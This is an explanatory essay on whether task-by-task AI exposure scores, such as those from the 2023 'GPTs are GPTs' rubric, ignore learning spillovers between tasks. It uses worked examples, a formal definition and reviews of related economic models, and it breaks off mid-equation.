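# Do task-level automation estimates ignore learning spillovers between tasks?

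## How exposure studies score jobs task by task

Exposure studies estimate how far artificial intelligence (AI) could affect people's jobs. A researcher takes the list of tasks that make up an occupation, judges for each task whether an AI system could speed it up or perform it, and adds the judgments into a single number. An occupation is a kind of job, such as paralegal or dishwasher. A task is a unit of work that an occupational database lists separately, such as "review contracts". The number at the end, the exposure score, is the share of an occupation's tasks that an AI system could speed up or perform under a stated rule. The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on this approach to describe which workers AI may reach, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

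Exposure studies score each task separately. Critics object that people often get good at one task by doing another. For example, someone who has checked a few hundred contracts usually writes better ones. If these learning spillovers are large, a firm that automates routine tasks may lose skills that the task scores don't measure. The seriousness of this omission depends on what the scores measure and what people use them for.

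### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the task view in 2003, in a study of how computers had changed work. Computers replaced people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, and complemented people in nonroutine tasks that require analysis or dealing with others. Most jobs contain some of each. A bookkeeper adds up columns of figures and also advises clients against bad decisions, so we can't answer well whether computers will replace bookkeepers without considering the job's tasks separately. A machine can automate a task, performing it instead of a person, or augment it, helping a person who still performs the task and is responsible for the result.

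In 2017 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label some occupations as a whole, rather than task by task, and used a statistical classifier to label the rest. Most research on AI exposure since then has scored individual tasks.

American studies take their task lists from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor and based partly on surveys of workers. Version 27.2, which the best-known exposure study used, covered 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. It also included 2,087 "detailed work activities", broader descriptions that several occupations can share. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and to an online merchant who emails a confirmation. An AI system can do more for the merchant, but a rater who sees only the activity cannot tell which job it describes.

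### The 2023 rubric

Most later work builds on the scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They scored tasks by their exposure to large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that answer in text. A task is exposed if access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality means that a third party, usually whoever receives the work, would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The authors admitted that the threshold of one half was somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

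The rater imagines being "a worker with an average level of expertise in your role", with a laptop and an LLM. This LLM takes in at most 2,000 words of context and does not know the past year's facts unless the user supplies them. The rater then picks a label:

- E0, no exposure: the LLM does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality of the work. Tasks that need a lot of in-person contact also go here.
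- E1, direct exposure: a chat window such as ChatGPT's is enough to halve the time. Translation, summaries of medium-length documents and code written to instructions are typical.
- E2, exposure through software: the LLM alone falls short, but it is easy to imagine a tool built on top of it that would halve the time, such as one that searches a company's own records.
- E3, exposure through images: the LLM would need help from a system that can read, caption and create pictures. The authors merged this label into E2 for every analysis.

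The labels do not distinguish automation from augmentation, which the authors chose to leave open. For example, the rubric gives an E2 to an allergist's task of prescribing medication, because a model can guess at diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, even though a doctor must still make the final decision. The task would get the same label whether the doctor reads and corrects every note or signs without reading.

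The authors labeled the activities that obviously need hands, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the rest, along with a subset of the tasks. Most of these human raters did not know which occupations an activity came from. An early version of GPT-4 labeled every task using a slightly reworded rubric. Human and GPT-4 labels agreed on whether a task was directly exposed (E1) 81% of the time, but the correlation between them was only 0.22. Both sets of raters put about one task in seven in E1, so most of the agreement came from tasks that neither considered directly exposed. When choosing among E0, E1 and E2, the two sets of raters agreed 66% of the time.

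To get from tasks to an occupation, the authors took a weighted share. O\*NET marks each task as core or supplemental, and a core task counted double. If E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the three measures are:

$$\alpha = E1, \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2, \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

"GPTs are GPTs" offers $\alpha$ as a lower bound and $\zeta$ as an upper bound. It uses $\beta$ for most results, on the reasoning that a speed-up that needs extra software also needs extra investment. The average occupation scored 0.14 on $\alpha$, 0.30 on $\beta$ and 0.46 on $\zeta$ when humans rated the tasks, and 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55 when GPT-4 did.

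The headline figures come from $\beta$. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Survey researchers, writers and translators scored above 0.8 on the human ratings. Thirty-four occupations, among them dishwashers, stonemasons and roof bolters in mines, had no exposed tasks on any measure. Exposure rose with the preparation a job requires, then leveled off or fell slightly for jobs requiring four years or more. It was lower in occupations that rely on science, critical thinking and monitoring (in O\*NET, assessing one's own or others' performance in order to correct it).

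All of this describes the technology of early 2023. Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 rubric has raters imagine an agent that browses the web and works in office software through the worker's own accounts, so some tasks that counted as exposed in 2023 only with hypothetical software now count as directly exposed. People still quote the 80% and 19% figures as if they were current.

### A five-task job scored by hand

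Take an invented job, contracts assistant at a building-supplies firm, with five tasks. The labels below follow the 2023 rubric.

| Task | Status | Weight | Label | Score in $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standard supply contracts from instructions | Core | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Check long supplier contracts for unusual terms | Core | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Search the firm's past contracts to answer colleagues' questions | Supplemental | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |
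| Inspect disputed deliveries on site and decide whether the supplier broke the contract | Core | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Show visiting suppliers round the yard and explain the delivery rules | Supplemental | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 8. Only the drafting counts toward $\alpha$, which is 2/8 = 0.25. For $\zeta$ the two E2 tasks count in full, which gives 5/8 = 0.625. And for $\beta$:

$$\beta = \frac{2(1) + 2(0.5) + 1(0.5) + 2(0) + 1(0)}{8} = \frac{3.5}{8} \approx 0.44$$

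Each product in this sum multiplies one task's weight by its label, which the rater chose from that task's description alone. The inspections contribute 2 × 0 whether the assistant still reads contracts every day or has not read one for a year. Yet someone who decides whether a supplier broke a contract presumably learned what contracts say by drafting and checking them. Treating the sum as a description of the whole job therefore assumes that changes to the first three tasks do not affect the fourth.

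Two details of the rubric make the assumption stricter than it looks. First, the lowest possible score is zero, so a task that an LLM makes worse gets the same E0 label as a task it leaves untouched, and losses never reduce the total. Second, the rubric assumes a worker with average expertise in the role and holds that expertise constant, so the scores leave out any changes in skill from practice.

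The true effect on inspections could also be positive. The assistant might use the hours saved on drafting to spend more time at the yard and become a better inspector, and the score would miss that too. The omission doesn't matter if the goal is only to find which tasks an LLM could speed up this week. But the score becomes misleading when a reader takes 0.44 as the part of the job that AI will change and assumes that the remaining 0.56 will stay the same.

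### What the weights do

The same five labels can produce quite different scores, but weighting the tasks equally changes the assistant's $\beta$ only from 0.44 to 0.40. Eloundou and colleagues also saw little difference when they weighted tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, though they conceded that ignoring importance gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

Working time matters more. If the assistant spends 40% of the week on inspections, 25% on visitors, 20% on checking contracts, 10% on drafting and 5% on searching, $\beta$ drops to 0.225. A colleague with the same job title who spends half the week drafting, 20% checking contracts and 10% on each of the other tasks scores 0.65. Only the colleague's score is above the "half of tasks exposed" mark.

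Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimated time shares for tasks in 661 occupations and criticized the two-to-one rule for core tasks as too coarse. They used O\*NET's worker survey, in which workers report whether a task belongs to their job and, if it does, how often they do it on a seven-step scale. Bouquet and Sheffi converted each step into occurrences per year (260 for "daily", 2,080 for "hourly or more") and divided each task's count by the total for the occupation. On average, an occupation's three largest tasks take up about 31% of the work. The survey has no information on how long a task lasts, so they treated every occurrence as equally long, which they acknowledge may understate the share of rare tasks that take a long time. When they assumed instead that nonroutine tasks take five times as long as routine ones, the original shares still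 explained 56% of the variation in the new ones.

The choice of weights changes the aggregate estimate. Tasks with an E2 label account for 42% of US labor input but about 51% of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of them. Weighting tasks by time share makes the score easier to interpret in hours or dollars. It still gives a small weight to a task that takes two hours a month, even if a newcomer learns the most in those two hours.

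The half-weight on E2 is a different sort of choice, and probably a larger one. An occupation in which every task needs software that nobody has built yet scores 0.5 on $\beta$, the threshold that headlines use. Mouchel and colleagues used the 2023 labels to count the US workers in occupations above 0.5 under different weights. The count was 5.5 million with a weight of zero, 36.2 million with one half, and 74.1 million with full weight. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much credit to give today for tools that do not exist. Seven newer models, given the updated rubric and retrieved evidence about current AI systems, put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the E2 and E3 classes, compared with 41% in the original GPT-4 labels. After the researchers also adjusted the scores toward observed use of Anthropic's model Claude, the score for court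 reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

### Caveats that stayed behind

Eloundou and colleagues recognized part of the problem, writing that it was unclear whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and whether this approach systematically leaves out skills that a job tacitly requires. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words or rules, so written task descriptions capture it poorly. The researchers also noted that tasks contain sub-tasks, some easier to automate than others, and that some tasks must come before others. They concluded that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown misrepresents how people do most of the work in an occupation. Their point about task order does not cover what workers learn from earlier tasks, but they list skill development in their conclusion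 as a subject for further research.

They did not predict when people would develop or adopt such systems, and they called exposure a proxy for potential economic impact, whether that impact helps workers or displaces them. Economists nonetheless "habitually equate" exposure with job loss, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026). del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the exposure literature and objected that the prevailing measures rate whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens. Survey evidence supports their objection. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of US workers about their use of generative AI and found that exposure scores only partly account for why people use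 it more in some jobs and tasks than in others. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used it.

In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced the 2023 scores through later research and policy work and found that it often left out the original caveats. Cohere (2026), the AI company whose research lab employs them, says the scores have reached Senate proposals. The economist Daron Acemoglu used them to estimate AI's effect on productivity. Studies of Denmark and the United Kingdom also used them, but had to translate American occupations into other classifications, and the Danish study could keep only the occupations that had a clean match. Other researchers have built newer measures, including some based on what people actually use AI for, but Lund and colleagues complain that policy analysts mostly still cite the 2023 numbers. The Bureau of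 Labor Statistics published its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026.

Lund and colleagues' sharpest criticism is of the task list itself. A list captures what someone can itemize and misses what connects the items, which they say includes tacit knowledge, relationships and the way work flows from one person to the next. They conclude that the scores show which work looks automatable when jobs are analyzed as sets of tasks, and that a different way of analyzing jobs would give a different distribution.

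### When the raters disagree

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) reran the 2023 rubric on identical task descriptions with three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The average share of a job's tasks that counted as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. The models gave matching labels as little as 57% of the time. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's own university, Northwestern, reports that one model put 3% of occupations in the high-risk group and another put 51% there. It also reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

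The choice of rater also affected conclusions about employment. When Yin and colleagues related the scores to county-level labor-market data, the estimated effect of exposure was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, and positive but insignificant with another's. They also call the method circular, since it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high exposure, but the university gives the same range as the share of an average job's tasks.

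Lund and colleagues report that the disagreement was largest for supervisory roles and for occupations that mix cognitive and physical tasks, and small for purely physical or purely linguistic work. They take this as a sign that the task breakdown fails where judgment and tacit knowledge matter most. That is a reasonable guess, and it fits the invented assistant, whose inspections are both physical work and a judgment about a contract. But the pattern could also arise because raters differ over which part of a mixed task dominates, the part a model can speed up or the part it can't. The rubric also describes a 2023 chatbot, and newer models may differ in how literally they apply that description.

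*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It measures exposure to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). Three recent models scored 17,951 O\*NET tasks under one new rubric. Their average occupation scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, and for each pair of models the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. So LLM ratings don't always vary as widely as Yin and colleagues found. The new scores correlate at about 0.92 with the 2023 $\beta$ across all tasks, but only at about 0.4 without the tasks that the new rubric rules out as physical. Part of the agreement between the new scores and $\beta$ therefore comes from physical tasks, which both measures rate as beyond a language model, and they agree much less about office work.

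The dispute over raters is only indirect evidence about learning spillovers. If every model and every human gave the contracts assistant's five tasks the same labels, the sum would be perfectly reliable, but the inspections would still add 2 × 0 to it.

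## What a learning spillover is and how it differs from other links between tasks

The zero that inspections add to the contracts assistant's score is misleading only if drafting and checking contracts make the assistant better at inspecting. Learning is one of several ways the tasks in a job can depend on each other. Economists have also modeled the other links, sometimes under almost the same name, and those links don't all change an exposure score in the same direction. An argument about learning spillovers therefore needs a definition that excludes them.

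### Learning by doing and tacit knowledge

Learning by doing means gaining productivity by performing work, as opposed to receiving instruction. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found a regular form of it in aircraft building. If the first airframe takes $b$ hours of labor, the $N$th takes

$$H(N) = b\,N^{-1/3}$$

so the eighth airframe takes half as long as the first, and the sixteenth about 40% as long.

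Kenneth Arrow brought this pattern into the theory of economic growth in 1962, with *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. Growth models at the time assumed that technology improved at a fixed rate, which Arrow called "basically a confession of ignorance". Arrow made improvement depend on experience instead. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Arrow surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Wright's curve seems to contradict this, since the factories improved while building more of the same thing.

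If Arrow was right about repetition, the assistant learns almost nothing from the hundredth standard supply contract, and a machine can take it over without reducing anyone's skill. Even on Wright's curve, most of the gain comes early. Either way, automating the same task can deprive a newcomer of a lot of useful practice and an experienced worker of hardly any.

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) explain why practice helps by treating skill as knowledge. Each time workers repeat an activity, they make a decision and learn something that improves the next one. On this view, practice at one task could improve performance at another whenever the information from the first is useful for the second. For example, an assistant who has seen how suppliers word their delivery terms knows what to look for when a pallet arrives broken.

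People learn much this way that they can't write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) contrasts tacit knowledge, which people often pick up through immersion and practice, with explicit knowledge, the fully specified rules and procedures. Earlier computers needed explicit rules, so they took over routine tasks and left much of the rest to people. Machine learning loosens that limit because a system can learn patterns from examples even when nobody could state them as rules.

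Experts still can't explain everything they know to newcomers, who have to learn the rest by doing the work. In his lecture slides, Autor asks whether people can gain judgment "without the sweat equity of grunt work" and leaves the question open.

Tacit knowledge and learning across tasks are separate ideas, though. The assistant may learn through drafting that one supplier always caps its liability at the invoice price, a fact that is easy to write down but still helps with inspections. A forklift driver's feel for the clutch is tacit but probably doesn't help with any of the job's other tasks.

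### The definition

Let $h_i$ be the time a worker has spent performing task $i$ so far, and let $a_j$ be that worker's productivity at task $j$, measured as output of a given quality per hour. In general $a_j$ can depend on the worker's whole record:

$$a_j = a_j(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_n)$$

Learning by doing means that $a_j$ rises with $h_j$. A learning spillover runs from task $i$ to task $j$ when practice at $i$ teaches the worker something that raises productivity at $j$:

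$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial h_i} > 0, \qquad i \neq j$$

The assistant's five tasks allow twenty such spillovers. The 2023 rubric holds expertise constant, so its scores leave out all twenty, along with the five cases of ordinary learning by doing.

The economist Philip Trammell uses the term in this sense in *Workflows and Automation*, where performing a task makes a worker more productive at that task and at related ones. The definition also covers machines if we let $h_i$ stand for a machine's experience. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) studies that case, with data in place of practice. It notes that if all tasks gained equally from the data, the model would reduce to a version of Arrow's, where productivity depends only on past production. Spillovers are presumably very unequal, which makes the argument about automation interesting. If they were equal, an hour of practice at any task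 would be as useful as an hour at any other, and the question would be easy.

A spillover can run in only one direction. Reading contracts plausibly helps a person inspect deliveries more than showing visitors round the yard does, but inspecting deliveries may or may not help them read contracts. A spillover can also be negative, when habits from one task interfere with another. $h_i$ counts only time spent performing the task, so it excludes time spent approving a machine's drafts, which may teach more or less than drafting does.

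A thought experiment helps distinguish learning spillovers from other links between tasks. Suppose a machine takes over task $i$ at no cost and does it exactly as well as the worker did. The worker spends the same time on task $j$ as before, with the same inputs, and works fewer hours overall. If the worker gets worse at $j$, or if a newcomer in this position never gets as good at it, practice at $i$ was supporting performance at $j$. Because the machine matches the worker's quality, $j$ can't suffer from worse inputs, and because the hours spent on $j$ are constant, it can't benefit from extra attention.

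### Learning as a reason for jobs with several tasks

Economists studied learning across tasks well before anyone scored tasks for exposure to AI. *Multitask Learning and the Reorganization of Work* (Lindbeck and Snower, 2000) described a shift from "Tayloristic" firms, where each worker specializes in a task, to "holistic" firms, where workers rotate between tasks and are expected to learn across them. It attributed the shift to production technology and information technology that make tasks complement each other, workers who prefer varied work, and workers versatile enough to do it. A firm choosing between the two systems must weigh the learning by doing that a worker loses at task $j$ when an hour moves to task $i$ against whatever learning spills over from $i$.

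In *Centralized Bargaining, Multitasking and Work Incentives*, Lindbeck and Snower argued that centralized wage agreements stop firms from using pay to encourage workers to apply experience from one set of tasks to another. This suggests that applying a skill to a different task may take effort, and that workers may not make that effort without a reason to. Spillovers would then depend on how a firm pays and organizes people as well as on the tasks.

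Jovanovic and Nyarko's 1997 paper on "stepping-stone" mobility applies the idea to careers rather than single jobs. It describes people who start in occupations where mistakes do little damage and take part of their skill with them to occupations where mistakes do more damage. The paper compares this with another explanation for why people at the top of a ladder have usually spent time lower down, which is that early work shows who is good at it. A firm that automates junior work loses training under the first explanation, while under the second it loses a way of choosing whom to promote but everyone's skill stays the same. Only the first involves a learning spillover, but under either one, senior staff would have years of junior work behind them.

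How much of a skill carries over to a new task depends on how similar that task is to the old one. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), a person who switches to a better technology temporarily loses some expertise, and loses more when the technological leap is bigger. Expecting this loss can be enough to keep the person from switching.

Robert Gibbons and Michael Waldman named the narrower idea of task-specific human capital in 2004. They argued that part of what people learn at work is specific to the tasks they perform, rather than fully general or tied to one employer. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated workers' skills at 38 kinds of task from American survey data. In their estimated model, as in earlier evidence, people who change occupation tend to move to jobs with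 similar task requirements. This fits Gibbons and Waldman's idea and would be hard to explain if skills were completely general or belonged to single occupations.

Strictly speaking, however, task-specific skill is the opposite of a spillover. Someone who learns coding as an economist can use it as a software engineer because both jobs include coding, so no skill has to transfer between different tasks. Whether a gain counts as a spillover therefore depends on how finely the task list divides the work. If an occupational database had a single entry for "work with contracts", getting better at checking contracts by drafting them would be learning by doing. O\*NET often lists such activities separately, so for an exposure study the same gain is a spillover. I think this makes the critics' complaint more precise, because the more finely a list divides work, the more learning crosses from one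 entry to another.

Learning spillovers are not the only explanation for why employers hire people for jobs instead of buying labor one task at a time, so the existence of jobs with many tasks doesn't show that spillovers are large. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, jobs stay broad because a worker who receives half-finished work must reconstruct what came before. Freund and Mann simply assume that jobs come bundled, and observe that economists have to answer email even if most of them are better at math.

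### Freed time that improves the remaining tasks

Tasks are also linked through time and attention, and of the other links, this one most resembles a learning spillover and most often works against it. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, every step of production must go well, so doing one step better makes the others worth more. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe. Autor argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that productivity gains in some tasks therefore almost always raise the economic value of the rest.

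Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. The qualities of the tasks multiply, and when a machine takes one over, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each of them better, which they call the focus mechanism. Suppose a lawyer has two tasks, reviewing documents and giving advice, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. With the day split evenly, the service is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If a machine reviews documents at a quality of 0.4, slightly worse than the lawyer did, the lawyer can spend the whole day on advice and the service is worth $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

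In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating another, so a firm can't decide what to automate one task at a time. Firms adopt automation in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they keep are the bottlenecks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up task scores linearly, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks complement each other.

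In this mechanism, the lawyer's advice depends on the hours spent on it today, not on past work. Now suppose that a lawyer who no longer reviews documents gives advice that is worse by a fraction $s$. The service is then worth $0.4(1 - s)$, and the client loses once $s$ exceeds 0.375. Both effects result from automating document review, but they have opposite signs, so a study that finds better advice after automation has measured their sum.

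Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans treats this as an example of the focus mechanism. He illustrates it with a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a radiologist who gives up routine triage for harder diagnosis. The essay ends with six questions to ask about any exposed occupation, including whether freed attention improves the remaining work and what expertise that work requires, but not whether people learned to do the last 10 percent by doing the other 90.

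### Workers who shift their effort

Freed time can matter even if the contributions of different tasks don't multiply together. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied AI adoption by firms from 2010 to 2023. They used resumes to identify the employees who build a firm's AI applications and what those applications do, then compared the applications with O\*NET's descriptions of each occupation's tasks. When a task's exposure in a firm rose by one standard deviation, the firm's demand for related skills fell by 2% relative to other tasks.

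An occupation's employment depended on how its AI exposure was spread across tasks. A customer-service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks, while software that files expense reports affects only one, so the worker can spend the saved hours on other work. Hampole and colleagues therefore measured both an occupation's mean exposure and how far it was concentrated in a few tasks. AI became cheaper to adopt for firms that had long hired from universities that later produced many AI specialists, and they used this to separate cause from effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, and a similar rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%.

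They describe this as evidence of "productivity spillovers across tasks within an occupation". The phrase can be confusing, because workers in their model don't need to learn anything and only move hours to tasks that the technology hasn't reached. Freund and Mann's model works through the same channel, so when AI processes documents, a lawyer who excelled at documents loses and a colleague who is better with clients gains.

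The 7.5% estimate bears indirectly on learning. If people had quickly become worse at their remaining tasks after giving up the automated ones, the firms in the study would have had less reason to keep them, so the estimate already includes the effect of any skill lost within five years. That suggests the loss was not overwhelming. But the study measured employment, not how well people worked, and its data mostly predate generative AI.

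### Steps that share one human check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at the order of the work. They call a "step" what exposure studies call a task. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, called a "chain", the person checks only the last one. Chaining requires fewer checks, but the whole chain has to succeed, and the person restarts it whenever it fails.

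Suppose a person needs time $t_r$ to prompt the AI and check step $r$, and the AI succeeds at each step $i$ with probability $q_i$. A chain from step $\ell$ to step $r$ then takes an expected time of

$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three consecutive steps, called A, B and C here:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
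|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, the person does A and B and the AI does C, for a total of $25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4$. If the AI does all three and the person checks only C, the total is $4 / (0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.90) = 15.6$. The AI gets B, even though a person does B about twice as fast, because B sits between A, which is slow for everyone, and the check at C. Chaining B with C alone would take 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

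Order can therefore matter as much as the number of exposed steps. MIT Sloan describes the researchers' comparison of lecturing and tutoring, which involve similar tasks. A lecturer prepares material in advance, and parts of that preparation can be automated as a chain. A tutor goes back and forth with a student, which leaves much less room to automate. An exposure score adds up the tasks without accounting for their order.

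Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions. They measured exposure with the human ratings from the 2023 rubric, and actual AI use with Anthropic's record of which O\*NET tasks people bring to its model Claude. Because O\*NET doesn't list tasks in order, they used the language model GPT-5-mini to order each occupation's tasks. They also used a catalog of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order.

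The first test was whether the steps people give to AI come in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the catalog. These runs are short, but longer than in a thousand random reshufflings of the same data.

They then compared similar tasks in different occupations to see whether AI is more likely to do a task when it also does the tasks next to it. Each adjacent AI task raised the probability by about 11 percentage points, or by 4 to 6 points after adjustment for the type of occupation or task. Tasks two places away made almost no difference after that adjustment. The catalog had too little AI use for this comparison.

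Finally, Demirer and colleagues asked whether jobs with scattered exposed steps use less AI than jobs with the same share of exposed steps close together. In the catalog, each standard deviation of scatter went with about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation less AI use. In O\*NET, the estimates had the expected sign but were too small to tell from zero. They attribute the difference to the guessed order in O\*NET. That is reasonable, but it leaves the result resting on a catalog where only 4% of steps have an AI-use label, and those labels come from an imperfect match to O\*NET. They call all three results associations and make no causal claim.

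Learning spillovers could produce some of the same patterns. If writing code helps a person debug it, firms will tend to give AI both steps or neither, because a person who didn't write the code would be less able to debug it. This would also produce runs of AI steps, but for a different reason. Demirer and colleagues distinguish their work from learning models in a footnote, but their tests don't separate the two explanations.

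The two ideas also conflict over how long checking takes. In the chain model, a person needs the same time to check the data scientist's report whether a person or the AI ran the analysis behind it. When Demirer and colleagues let firms redesign jobs, the person needs only the skill to check the last step, and the automated steps require no skill from anyone. But if the person checks C faster after doing B, or learned to check C by doing B for years, the chain takes longer than the formula gives. Suppose the check takes 8 instead of 4 for someone who hasn't done B. The chain then takes 31.2, which is still less than 35.4, but most of the saving is gone.

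### Spillovers that act today and spillovers that take years

Practice at one task can improve performance at another within minutes or over a decade. Writing a program, for example, can immediately make it easier to debug. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing a program and four hours debugging it, and an LLM now does the writing instantly. Exposure scores would suggest that this saves half the day, but the programmer now has to debug code they didn't write. Debugging would take five hours at 80% of the old speed and eight hours at half speed, which would eliminate the saving. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell making this argument.

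Here the programmer lost knowledge of one particular program. A colleague who takes over the code has to rebuild the same knowledge, and *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* treats this as the cost of splitting work. So the immediate spillover within one person is nearly the same as the cost of a hand-off between two people. Better comments and documentation would reduce both.

The slow kind of learning spillover builds a general ability. A lawyer who has reviewed thousands of documents has usually forgotten most of them but can recognize a dangerous clause. Good notes on any one document won't replace that ability.

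An immediate spillover shows up in a one-week trial of a new tool, because the debugging slows down at once. A slow one can stay hidden for years, since experienced staff keep most of the skill they already have, and the newcomers who would have gained it aren't senior yet. A firm can also respond sensibly to the immediate loss because it bears that loss itself, whereas the slow loss may fall on the worker or a future employer. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which this ends in a "human-capital trap".

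### Four hard cases

An accountant who uses a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and notice when the answer is absurd. Doing arithmetic by hand plausibly helps people judge whether an answer is about the right size, so there may well be a learning spillover. Offices nevertheless gave up long multiplication with little regret, and one reason may be that pupils practice it at school. Even if a spillover is real, an employer may have no reason to keep the task when people can practice it elsewhere. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so being able to catch their errors is of little use, though the same skill still helps people notice mistyped numbers.

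Coding produces both kinds of spillover to debugging. Writing a program teaches the programmer about that program, and writing many programs teaches programming. If the AI that wrote the code can also find and fix its faults, the programmer's lost skill lowers output only when the AI fails and a person has to step in. The same loss of skill can therefore reduce output a lot with one generation of tools and only a little with the next.

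**Document review and legal advice.** All the links can occur between these two tasks. When AI reviews the documents, the lawyer has more time for the client, which is the focus mechanism. If the AI also drafts the advice and the lawyer checks only the draft, the two tasks form a chain. The lawyer may also have learned what to advise by reviewing documents, which would be a learning spillover. Senior lawyers' long experience of review doesn't show how much it taught them, because firms also used those years to choose whom to promote. A comparison of similar lawyers who did more or less review for reasons unrelated to their talent would show how much review teaches.

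A cashier scans items and then takes payment, but one person may do both only because the customer is standing there and a second cashier would cost more. Suppose a machine takes the payments and the cashier now scans all day. If scanning gets slower, the cause could be lost practice with the till and with customers, which would be a learning spillover, or it could be boredom or a sore wrist. The derivative in the definition can't distinguish these causes, so the definition also requires the gain to come from something the worker learned. A shop could check by giving the cashier breaks from scanning as long as the payments used to take. If the speed recovers, taking payments had been giving the cashier a rest.

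## What spillovers do to the gains from automating part of a job

If an AI system can do two of a job's five equal tasks, the job's exposure score is 0.4. With learning spillovers, automating those tasks saves the worker less than two days of a five-day week, because a worker who gives up two tasks gets slower at the other three. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell argues that the first tasks a firm automates in such a job may add little or no output, while the last ones add a lot. Economists call this pattern convexity, meaning that each further task automated adds more output than the one before.

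Trammell offered the idea as one possible explanation for why LLMs can do many small tasks yet haven't had large effects on productivity.

### From the design of jobs to the size of the savings

Employers hire people for jobs with several tasks and rarely pay by the task, and a learning spillover would explain why. The programmer who spends half the day coding and half debugging finishes a program in one day. If the firm hires a coder and a separate debugger instead, the same program takes $0.5 + 0.5/p$ days of labor, where $p$ is the speed of debugging someone else's code relative to debugging one's own. At $p = 0.75$ that is about 1.17 days, so the firm won't split the job unless specialists are fast enough, or cheap enough, to make up for the extra sixth of a day.

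When an LLM does the coding, the programmer is in the same position as the hired debugger, and the remaining work takes

$$\frac{0.5}{p}$$

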